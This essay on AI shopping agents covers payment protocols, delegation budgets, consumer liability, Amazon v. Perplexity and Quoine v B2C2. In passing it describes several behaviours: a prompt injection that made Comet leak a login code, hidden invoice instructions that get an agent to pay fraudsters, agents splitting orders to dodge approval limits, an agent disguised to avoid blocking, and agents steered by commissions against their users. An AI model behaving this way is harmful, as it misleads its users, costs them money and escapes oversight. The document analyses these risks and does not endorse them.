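Visa and Mastercard are adapting the tokens they already use for phone payments. Visa's version ties the token to one agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Mastercard's Agent Pay links an agent to a customer's account and notifies the merchant and the bank that an agent is involved. A companion product, Verifiable Intent, records what the buyer wanted.

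x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, works differently. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that went almost unused for decades. An agent requests some data, the website replies with a price, and the agent's wallet signs a transfer of stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. This suits payments of a fraction of a cent, which card fees would swallow.

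| Scheme | Who holds the payment credentials | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A credential provider | Depends on the payment method; AP2 supplies evidence only |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The payment provider, which issues a token | Card rules, usually the bank or the merchant for fraud |
| Visa and Mastercard | The bank and the card network | Card rules, as above |
| x402 | Whoever controls the wallet's key | The payer, unless the seller agrees to a refund |

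These schemes can be combined. AP2 has sample code for x402 payments, so a signed mandate could limit what an agent spends in stablecoins, but it couldn't reverse a payment already sent to a fraudster.

### Use in 2026

The best-known product, OpenAI's Instant Checkout, has already failed once. OpenAI launched it on 29 September 2025, using the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and withdrew it in March 2026, after five months by Vaughn's count in Forkast. *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that it was prone to errors and that merchants thought its 4% fee too high. OpenAI had planned to add more than a million merchants from the e-commerce platform Shopify, but Shopify's president put the number using such tools at about a dozen, according to TechRound. TechRound also reports that people researched products in ChatGPT but did not finish the purchase there.

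The protocol continued after the product ended. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) expected the protocol to support purchases through merchants' own apps inside ChatGPT, but the research firm Forrester observed that most merchants with such apps seemed to send customers to their own websites to pay.

OpenAI's second attempt relies on the card networks. It announced a partnership with Visa in June 2026, without a launch date, and released ChatGPT Wallet in November with Visa, Mastercard and American Express. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the user reviews the items, total and card before each transaction and approves them with her face or fingerprint. The card network then issues a substitute card number. Only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro can use the wallet, and some websites may block its purchases by mistake. OpenAI plans to add spending limits that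 would let the agent buy without asking each time.

AP2 seems to be at an earlier stage. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* offers sample agents that use mock payment providers, and predicts that users will delegate whole purchases "in the near future". In the August 2026 version of UCP, AP2 is an optional extension that works only if both the business and the shopping platform support it.

The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard's management told investors agentic commerce volumes were not yet significant, though they were growing weekly. Cointelegraph's *OpenAI launches AI payments in ChatGPT with Visa, Mastercard and Amex* cites a Juniper Research estimate of $8 billion worldwide in 2026, rising to $1.5 trillion by 2030. The total would have to grow about 3.7-fold every year for four years, so I would not plan a business around that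 forecast.

Software developers may be the first users to commonly let agents buy things without their involvement. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy computing power or access to other services within limits the user has set. These products are standardised, so an agent is less likely to buy the wrong one.

### When one agent hires another

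The furniture workshop's agent might hire a haulage agent, which might hire a booking agent to find a lorry. AP2 doesn't yet cover such chains. An open mandate works only with the key of the agent it names, so the haulage agent couldn't pay with the mandate given to the workshop's agent. The workshop's agent would have to sign the payment for the lorry itself, and the payment record wouldn't show that another agent had chosen the lorry.

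*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording who authorised whom by extending the standards behind the "Log in with Google" button. A service would receive one credential that identifies the user, one that identifies the agent, and one that records what the user has delegated to that agent. The third credential adds the agent's authority to the kind of identifier that might have helped Scott Shambaugh. The paper also proposes using software to translate plain-language instructions into explicit permissions that people can audit. The permissions have to be explicit because a bank can enforce a limit such as "no more than $800 to these three hauliers", but not an instruction to "be sensible about haulage".

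Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, consider longer chains and argue that an agent should pass on only the permissions a subtask needs. If the workshop's owner allows $5,000 a month for timber and delivery, her agent might let the haulage agent spend up to $800 until Friday, and the haulage agent might let the booking agent spend up to $300 on one lorry.

Shrinking the limit at each step doesn't control the total. If the workshop's agent hires ten haulage agents with $800 each, every one of them has far less than $5,000, but together they can spend $8,000. If the agent has a budget B, spends s itself and gives its n helpers limits of b₁ to bₙ, it needs

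s + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

The same condition applies to every subagent that delegates to other subagents. Someone has to keep a running total of spending across the whole delegation tree, and a payment provider that sees only one branch can't do that.

It can be unclear who is responsible for a mistake even when spending is under control. Suppose the workshop's agent chooses a haulage agent with good reviews, which passes the request to a booking agent but leaves out the date. The booking agent takes the cheapest slot, the lorry comes on the wrong day, and the sawmill charges $400 for storage. All three agents stayed within their limits, and the booking agent did exactly what it was told. The owner has to dispute the bill with three companies, two of which she has never heard of.

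Tomašev and colleagues worry about agents that pass instructions along without questioning them. They propose a "liability firebreak", a point in the chain of agents where an agent must either take responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. Similarly, a homeowner usually deals with one building contractor that answers for its subcontractors. But an agent's promise to take responsibility is only as reliable as the company behind it. That company will charge for the risk, so cheap agents will probably come without the promise.

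### Who pays for a mistake

US law protects consumers much better against thieves than against people they have trusted. A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. For a debit card, the cap is $50 if she reports the loss within two business days of learning of it, and generally $500 after that. If she ignores a statement for more than 60 days, she can lose everything taken after that point. This is a danger with an agent that makes small payments nobody checks. Card networks often promise more protection than the law requires.

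These caps apply only if the payment was unauthorised. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, the rule for debit cards and bank transfers, a consumer who gives her card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable for what that person spends, even beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. An agent that overspends seems similar to the co-worker, but the rule refers to a "person", and software isn't one. The consumer would probably be liable whether a court treated the agent as her tool, in which case she made the payment herself, or treated its developer as the person she trusted with the card.

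The credit card rule protects her only if whoever used the card lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and an agent with valid credentials will often appear to have authority. A mandate could help her if the agent overspent, because a bank that approved $240 against a signed limit of $200 would struggle to argue that she had authorised the charge. The same mandate hurts her case if the agent stayed under $200 but bought the wrong tickets.

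The workshop's owner has weaker protection, because Regulation E covers only consumer accounts. Much of the protection for a business account depends on the contract with the bank.

In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If someone used a lost or stolen card, the customer bears at most €50, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank must show that she authorised the payment, and a record of the card's use is not enough by itself.

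The directive also requires most remote payments to have strong authentication linked to a specific amount and payee. A user who approves an open mandate with her fingerprint on Monday has approved only a maximum and a list of sellers, so it isn't clear that this authenticates a payment her agent makes on Friday. One workaround is to treat the payment as initiated by the merchant, as hotels do when they charge a guest who never arrives. The directive lets the payer reclaim such a payment within eight weeks if she hadn't agreed to an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. A charge below her own limit would rarely qualify for this refund.

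Neither system deals well with an authorised agent that makes an honest mistake. The rules depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, and she did authorise something. She may be able to return the goods. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but not from tickets for an event on a fixed date. Contract law determines whether the sale binds her at all, and a Singapore court had to apply it to trading software in *Quoine v B2C2*.

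Prompt injection is harder still, because if a hidden instruction in an invoice causes the agent to pay a fraudster, no one has stolen the card and the agent had permission to pay invoices. This resembles a scam in which a customer is tricked into sending the money herself, and refunds for such scams have traditionally been much harder to get than refunds for card theft. Payment rules also assign no share of the loss to the company that built the agent, even though that company is often best placed to prevent the error. The user would have to pursue the company separately, and its terms of service probably disclaim liability.

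### How often to ask

If the user must approve every purchase, as in ChatGPT Wallet, most of the legal doubt goes away. But the agent then can't buy tickets that sell out in four minutes while she is asleep.

People also stop reading requests that appear often. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Those permissions covered access to contacts and location, and people may take more care over money. But a workshop owner whose agent places eight orders a day would see about 2,000 requests in a working year, nearly all of them for acceptable orders.

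An owner's signature looks the same whether or not she reads the request. Tomašev and colleagues warn about adding a person to the chain who has no meaningful control and mainly absorbs the blame, which the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone". An owner who taps "approve" forty times a week may be close to that position. The bank and the merchant both have proof of her consent, even though she has hardly looked at the requests.

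A user could ask to review only her large orders. Suppose one order in eight is large, and large orders make up 70% of her spending. If she reviews these carefully and catches 80% of their errors, she protects 56% of the money at risk, assuming errors are equally common in large and small orders. If she skims every order and catches 10% of the errors, she protects 10%. Reviewing everything is better here only if she still catches more than 56% of errors despite the extra requests.

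An agent or an attacker can get around a threshold by splitting a $900 order into two of $450. AP2's budget condition, which caps total spending under a recurring mandate, would limit how much could be spent this way, as long as the credential provider tracks the total. Visa promises approved merchants and required approval steps as well as spending limits.

The agent should also ask the owner before making a first payment to a new supplier, even one for $40, and before accepting a change to an existing supplier's bank details. These requests would be rare enough for her to read each one. If the sawmill's bank details changed, she could phone to check before approving the new account.

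## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether a platform may refuse a user's agent

A signed mandate can prove that a shopper sent an agent, but it doesn't oblige a store to serve that agent. Amazon has spent more than a year trying to keep out one shopping agent, which works inside Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Amazon's lawsuit led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on who is responsible when an AI agent uses a customer's account.

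### What Comet does on Amazon

Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to order a phone charger. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The Assistant isn't a persistent agent, because it waits for a request before each task, but a persistent agent that shopped every week would need the same access.

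According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon claims that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of shopping, and that Perplexity later resumed it with its agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says that Amazon refused permission before Comet came out. Browsers identify themselves with a line of text called a user-agent string, and Perplexity declined to add one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying when Amazon sent it a formal demand to stop.

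### The case so far

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

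In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for a claimant who seems likely to win at trial. She found that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had collected there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold.

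Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) reports that at the hearing in June, the appeal judges seemed sceptical of Perplexity's argument that its agents gain authorisation through their users. But on 4 August they overturned the injunction on a different ground. They held that "access" means entering a computer system, and that the user had entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help. Perplexity itself probably hadn't accessed the system, so the judges didn't need to decide whether it had permission.

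The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals (Mondaq, *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*). They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had complained, among other things, that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price for the customer. The judges wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

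Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September. Eleven days later it filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the new complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported that a federal judge had dismissed part of the complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The mobile version may communicate with Amazon differently, which would matter because the August ruling depended on how the desktop version works. Neither company has yet won at trial.

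### The two arguments

Amazon's argument runs as follows.

1. The owner of a private computer system decides who may enter it.
2. A customer's login admits only the customer, who has agreed to terms that forbid unauthorised AI agents.
3. Perplexity's servers tell the Assistant how to navigate the store, so Perplexity enters the account along with the customer.
4. Amazon told Perplexity to stay out, so Perplexity is trespassing.

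Perplexity's argument needs fewer steps.

1. Amazon allows its customers to browse and buy.
2. Whatever a customer may do by hand, she may also do with a tool.
3. The Assistant is a tool like autofill, the browser feature that completes an address form, a comparison that ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) describes. Only the customer enters the account, and Amazon has already let her in.

The appeals court rejected Amazon's claim that Perplexity enters the account, at least under these two laws. It did not adopt Perplexity's broader principle that a customer may use any tool she likes. In 2016 the same court had ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook told it to stop. The judges in that case reasoned that a bank could throw out someone who arrived with a shotgun, even if a friend had lent him the key to a safe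 deposit box there.

The court treated the Assistant differently from Power's software because Power's own systems had caused messages to go directly through Facebook, whereas Comet sends everything through the user's computer. That distinction is a weak basis for policy. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own servers, so that the user could close her laptop while the Assistant shopped, the same request would get her the same charger, but Perplexity might be liable. Cooley notes that greater control by the AI company could also change the result. A persistent agent that works overnight on a company's servers would therefore get less protection from this ruling than Comet does, while an OpenClaw agent on its owner's computer might get more.

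The ruling also leaves Amazon free to block agents it can recognise, close accounts and sue for breach of contract. A contract claim is easiest to bring against customers, because they agreed to the terms, but few retailers want to sue their customers.

### A personal shopper, a screen reader and a bulk buyer

Suppose a customer gives Tom, her personal shopper, her password and a list. Few people would call Tom a hacker, and Perplexity's principle would protect him, but the August ruling might protect him less than it protects Perplexity. The court read "whoever" in the CFAA to mean a person, and Tom is a person who enters the account from his own laptop. If Amazon ordered him to stop, the Power Ventures decision suggests that the customer's consent might not be enough. If the right to appoint an agent covers software but not Tom, the court can hardly have recognised a general one.

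Amazon does have a reason to treat Tom and Perplexity differently. Tom can lose one customer's password, but a fault at Perplexity could affect every Comet user who shops at Amazon.

Screen readers, which read web pages aloud to blind users and let them operate the pages from the keyboard, are a hard case for Amazon's position. If a site owner could exclude any software it disliked, it could exclude screen readers too, although US disability law would probably stop a large retailer from doing so. Some screen readers can now send an image of the page to an AI service for a description, much as Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity. Comet also chooses the next click, and a blind customer may want that help on a cluttered page, so a ban on all AI tools would be hard to justify to her.

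Perplexity's principle doesn't protect a reseller whose bot uses false accounts to buy 500 games consoles from a shop that allows one per customer, because he may not do that by hand either. The principle works less well when a bot breaks no limit. A customer may check the price of a charger as often as she likes, but she'll soon get bored of doing it by hand. If 100,000 customers ask their agents to check a price every minute, the shop receives 144 million requests a day, although each customer is only doing what she was always allowed to do.

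A shop can deal with that by limiting visits per account, without knowing whether the visitor is a person. To justify a right to exclude AI agents just for being AI agents, Amazon has to point to problems that ordinary limits can't solve. The strongest candidates are security and concealment.

### Security and disguise

Amazon complained that the Assistant sends private account information to Perplexity's servers (Ballard Spahr, 2026). The appeals court found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing, but some evidence outside the case supports them. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could make Comet fetch a login code from the user's email and post it publicly. Perplexity also faces a proposed class action from November 2026, which alleges that Comet sent the company the address of every page users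 visited, even after they switched off access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on that claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*.

A customer might accept these risks for herself, just as she might give Tom her password. But Amazon bears some of the risk too, because merchants often pay for fraudulent orders.

Perplexity's refusal to identify the Assistant is harder to defend. A shop that recognises an agent could ask the agent's owner to confirm an unusual order, or notice that a particular company's agent keeps making the same mistake. Identification would not hurt the user if Amazon served agents that identified themselves. But Amazon had already announced that it wouldn't, so identifying the Assistant would have got it blocked. Developers have good reason to disguise their agents as long as disguise gets them past such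 a block.

### How platforms set their rules in 2026

In September Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said such services should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

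The analogy has some merit. California has required delivery apps to get a restaurant's agreement since 2021, after apps listed restaurants that had never signed up and the restaurants got the blame for cold food. But a delivery app presents the restaurant to the public as part of its own service. Muse and Comet act for people who already have Amazon accounts, so they are more like a friend who collects a customer's takeaway.

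Amazon's own Buy for Me agent places orders on other retailers' websites, and in January 2026 small retailers complained that Amazon had included them without asking. Amazon let them opt out, which fits Hendrickson's principle, but each shop has to find out for itself that it has been included. In November, etailment's *Amazon plant Produktdatenbank aus fremden Shopdaten* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon was planning a product database, built partly by crawling other retailers' websites, to improve its assistant, Alexa for Shopping. Amazon has not decided whether to go ahead.

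eBay changed its user agreement in February 2026 to ban "buy-for-me agents" and other software that places orders without human review, unless eBay gives permission. Shopify had already asked in 2025 that automated purchases from its merchants include a final review before payment. In January 2026 it joined Google in launching the Universal Commerce Protocol, through which a shop can tell agents what they may do there. These rules differ in how welcoming they are, but none gives a customer's agent a right to enter.

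### Who gains from closing the door

Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to protect its own AI tools and its advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Perplexity said in a statement that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's ads (quoted in The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). Amazon's advertising brought in more than $56 billion in 2024, so the motive is plausible, but Amazon could also have a genuine security concern.

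Suppose a shop earns $2 on each order and $1 from the ads a human shopper sees. If agents take over 100 of these orders, the shop loses $100 of ad revenue, so it gains from agents only if they bring more than 50 extra orders. But if those 100 customers would otherwise take their agents to a competitor, refusing the agents costs the shop $300. A small shop with many competitors should therefore let agents in, while a shop that customers feel unable to leave can refuse them and keep its ad revenue. This makes the freedom to refuse worth most to companies that already have market power.

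Some economists distinguish two kinds of market that could grow out of such decisions. In a walled garden, a platform decides which agents may enter, as Apple does with apps in its store. In an open web of agents, any buyer's agent can contact any seller's agent, as any browser can open any public website. Comet fits neither model, because Amazon offers no selling agent for it to contact and it clicks through pages designed for people instead. Sites that depend on advertising have a reason to resist agents that browse this way.

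The owner of a walled garden can protect customers by removing fraudulent agents, letting customers rate the rest and insuring people against mistakes. But it can also raise its fees, and customers may end up with a separate agent for each garden, none able to compare prices across all of them. In an open market, a buyer's agent could ask a thousand sellers directly, so a platform that charges for introductions would have to offer something else, such as settling disputes. Open markets, however, need shared standards and ways to find trustworthy sellers, which take competitors years of cooperation to develop.

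Opening platforms to agents also doesn't guarantee that power will be widely spread. If most buyers use the same two or three agents, the companies behind those agents can charge sellers for a place near the top of their recommendations. If Perplexity wins in court, some of Amazon's power might move to Perplexity, OpenAI or Google.

### Agents that serve their supplier

A customer who uses the platform's own agent faces a different problem, because the platform may profit from what the agent buys. An early example comes from the 1980s, when most U.S. travel agents booked flights on computer systems owned by airlines, including American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo. The systems tended to list their owners' flights first, and travel agents often booked from the top of the screen. Federal regulators banned biased displays in 1984.

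Amazon's search results show a similar pattern. In 2023, the economists Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay used records of what shoppers saw to show that Amazon ranked its own brands above similar products, though they can't rule out that these brands were better in ways they couldn't observe. AI assistants can also have a financial interest in how they rank results. When several merchants sold the same product, OpenAI ranked them partly by whether they used Instant Checkout. OpenAI justified this as a convenience to users, which may be true, but it also earned a fee from merchants that used Instant Checkout.

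People may not notice when an assistant is selling to them. Brian Jay Tang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 179 people, some of whom used a chatbot that worked targeted ads into its answers. Participants had trouble spotting the ads, and rated answers with unlabelled ads more highly than answers without ads. Once they learned about the ads, they considered them manipulative. The study didn't involve purchases, so it doesn't show how much money people would lose if an agent steered what they bought.

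The furniture workshop could lose a little on each order, and those losses could add up. Suppose a timber marketplace gives the workshop a free buying agent. One sawmill offers a load of oak for $1,000 and pays the marketplace a 2% commission. Another charges $1,030 and pays 5%. If the agent chooses the more expensive oak, the marketplace earns $51.50 instead of $20 and the workshop loses $30. The mandate wouldn't prevent this, because the order is within the spending limit and the oak is fine. An agent from an independent company like Perplexity isn't necessarily better, since that company could accept commissions too.

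### A duty of loyalty and a right of access

The law already forbids human agents to take secret commissions from the other side. In 2021 the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a duty of loyalty for companies that hold people's personal data. If extended to shopping agents, this duty could stop a supplier from letting sellers' payments influence what the agent buys. Disclosure is a milder remedy, but it works poorly here because people use an agent to avoid reading the page where the disclosure would appear.

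Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the main objection in 2019, in response to an earlier proposal of this kind. They argued that a company funded by advertising can't be loyal to its users without betraying its shareholders. Law firms and investment advisers also have owners and still owe their clients loyalty, but most of them charge the client. A strict duty might therefore end free shopping agents. A 4% commission on purchases of $3,000 a year is $120, which an agent could replace with a subscription of $10 a month. Some people couldn't afford that, though many of them already pay for the commission through higher prices.

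Proving disloyalty would also be difficult, since an agent might choose the more expensive oak for many reasons. But a regulator could run a test that is impossible with a human buyer: give the agent the same thousand orders with commissions switched on and then off, and compare what it buys.

A loyal agent is of little use if shops won't admit it, so others propose a right of access, for which European banking has a working model. Before the second Payment Services Directive, budgeting and payment services often logged in to bank accounts with customers' passwords, much as an unlabelled shopping agent does now. The directive required banks to admit licensed services that have the customer's consent, and those services must identify themselves to the bank. A bank can refuse one only for objective reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access.

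Shops can fairly object that they aren't banks. A customer refused by one shop can usually go to another, and a small retailer shouldn't have to build a separate entrance for software. Licences would also favour large AI companies over a volunteer project like OpenClaw. And Amazon paid for the reviews and search tools that other companies' agents would use without looking at the ads that help fund them. Lawmakers could meet some of these objections by limiting the duty to the largest platforms, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does with other obligations, and by letting platforms charge agents a reasonable fee. They could also make the ban on secret commissions a condition of the licence, so that a platform could refuse any agent that a seller is paying.

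## Quoine v B2C2: who is bound when software makes a contract

Once a shop allows an agent to deal with it, the agent may agree to a contract that nobody on its side wanted, and a court may have to decide whether the contract stands. The leading judgment is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), about trading software that exchanged cryptocurrency at roughly 250 times the market price. The software was far simpler than a language model, and the court's reasoning depended on that simplicity.

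### Thirteen trades in one night

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also did about 98% of the market-making on the exchange, which means keeping offers to buy and sell open so that other customers can always trade. Its software set prices from those on other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this software, which lost access to those prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days the existing offers dwindled.

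B2C2, an English trading firm, used a program that based its prices on the 20 best offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of it, had foreseen that there might be too few offers to price from. To keep the program running, he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

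Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in the user agreement that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine pointed to a risk notice on its website that let it cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that Quoine had not done enough to bring the notice to users' attention. Quoine's main remaining argument was that the trades were a mistake, but it lost by four judges to one. B2C2 won a right to damages but not the bitcoin itself, because the price had since risen so much that the trial judge thought making Quoine hand it over would be too harsh.

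### Why the programmer's knowledge mattered

Courts don't usually undo a contract because it was a bad bargain. In Singapore, a court can undo one if one side was wrong about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side knew it. If the other side didn't know but should have, the court can undo the contract only if that side behaved unconscionably. In 2005 Singapore's Court of Appeal released an online retailer from its contracts to sell more than 1,600 laser printers, which it had listed at S$66 instead of S$3,854. The buyers had realised that the price was an error.

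Because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, the majority looked for the person whose decisions had produced the price. B2C2's program was deterministic, like Walmart's negotiating chatbot, so when Boonen wrote it he in effect settled how it would respond to any input. The judges asked whether he had written it knowing that only somebody making a mistake would accept a price of 10 bitcoin, and intending to take advantage. They also took into account anything that he or the people running the program learned before the trades, because otherwise a firm could find out that its program was exploiting an error, leave it running and plead ignorance.

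The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had lowered the fallback price twice, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and he knew nothing about the fault at Quoine. This was enough to defeat Quoine's argument. The majority added that the two customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. They compared the fault to a lie by Quoine that led the customers to accept B2C2's offer. The deal with B2C2 would still stand if B2C2 knew nothing about the lie.

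Quoine urged the judges to imagine the traders meeting face to face on a trading floor. The judges refused, because both sides had chosen to trade by machine and had given up the chance to look at each deal before it was made.

### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew about the trades and the state of the market would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen evidently did, since at 6.15 the next morning he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority answered that the email showed only what he thought afterwards, and that a man who had planned to exploit such a fault would hardly have reported it. Mance thought that, whether or not Boonen had planned it, keeping the windfall was unfair once both sides knew about the error and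 could reverse it without harming anyone else.

Mance's approach makes automated trading less certain. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance would have protected innocent later buyers, and nobody argued that these sales prevented the trades from being undone. But in a market full of agents, an order might set off a dozen further deals before anyone noticed, and a firm whose purchase a court later undid would still owe the goods to its own customers.

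### When nobody chose the price

The majority's method works only if a person decided what the program would do. Boonen did when he typed in the number 10, but if the furniture workshop's agent pays $1,150 for a load of oak, nobody chose that figure. The developer had never heard of the workshop when it trained the model, and the owner only told the agent to buy timber at the lowest cost. The article *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses this gap in Singapore's law of mistake. The trial judge in *Quoine* foresaw the problem and expected the law to develop, particularly for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own.

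The word "deterministic" can mislead here. A developer can set up many language models so that the same input almost always gives the same output. The $1,150 would then be repeatable, but that wouldn't mean anyone had chosen it.

A court could ask instead what the owner knew. The owner of a persistent agent keeps learning about its deals as it makes them. Suppose she reads on Friday that her agent has been buying from a sawmill whose software keeps misplacing a decimal point, and she leaves the agent running. When it orders again on Monday, she knows about the mistake. Refusing to read the reports wouldn't safely protect her, because Singapore's courts treat deliberate blindness as knowledge. The case is harder if she is merely too busy to read them.

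The agent's own records might also show that it noticed the error, for example in a note such as "This price is obviously wrong, so order quickly." If a human buyer had written that note, a court would normally treat his employer as knowing what he knew. If the agent is only a tool, it isn't clear that anybody knew. A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to why it acted. Mance was in the minority in 2020, but his question suits language models better than the majority's because it avoids these difficulties. A judge can answer it by looking at the price and the market.

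### The rules so far

In the United States, Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The act is law in 49 states, and New York has its own statute. In the official comments, the drafters treated an electronic agent as its user's tool and assumed that it would stay within its preset programming. They also anticipated programs that could learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the law to them.

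Section 14 doesn't settle what happens when the software makes an error. Under section 10, a person who makes an error while dealing with a machine, for instance by ordering 11 chairs instead of one, can cancel the order if the machine gave no chance to correct it and the person acts promptly. Someone whose own software makes an error has no similar right under section 10 and has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

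The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), published its Model Law on Automated Contracting with a guide for legislators. The Model Law expressly covers non-deterministic systems. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, what a system does counts as the act of the person who uses the system to do it, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, a court could consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. These could be different people if, for example, a timber marketplace supplied and configured the workshop's agent.

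Article 8, which countries may leave out, softens this rule. It stops a party from relying on an action by the other side's system if two conditions hold:

- the other side could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the party relying on it knew, or should have known, that the other side did not expect it.

This comes close to Mance's dissent. The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a resolution adopted without a vote, recommends the model law to all countries, but the law has force only where a legislature enacts it. The UN Information Service (2024) counts more than a hundred jurisdictions that have enacted the commission's earlier texts on electronic commerce, so wide but slow adoption is plausible.

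Businesses can also write their own rules into their contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this at the European Law Institute, titled *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. Their May version was a working draft that the institute had not approved. The institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumers in 2025, but these are also only proposals.

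The best-known case about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

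The tribunal held Air Canada liable for careless misinformation, not for breaking a contract that the chatbot had made. Its decisions also don't bind other courts, so *Moffatt* gives little guidance on agents that bargain. But other courts will probably also reject a company's attempt to blame its software.

### Three deals that go wrong

Suppose the sawmill's selling agent offers oak for $4 a load when it is worth $1,000, and the workshop's agent orders ten loads. The price is wrong by the same factor as in *Quoine*. Under the majority's approach, the sawmill would have to show that the workshop's owner, or whoever set up her agent, knew about such errors and meant to exploit them. An instruction to "buy at the lowest cost" probably wouldn't show that, but "look for pricing errors and order before anyone notices" would. Under Mance's approach or Article 8, the sawmill could get out of the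 deal, because anyone can see that $4 is an error. If the price were $700, the sawmill would probably have to deliver, since sawmills sometimes sell surplus stock cheaply.

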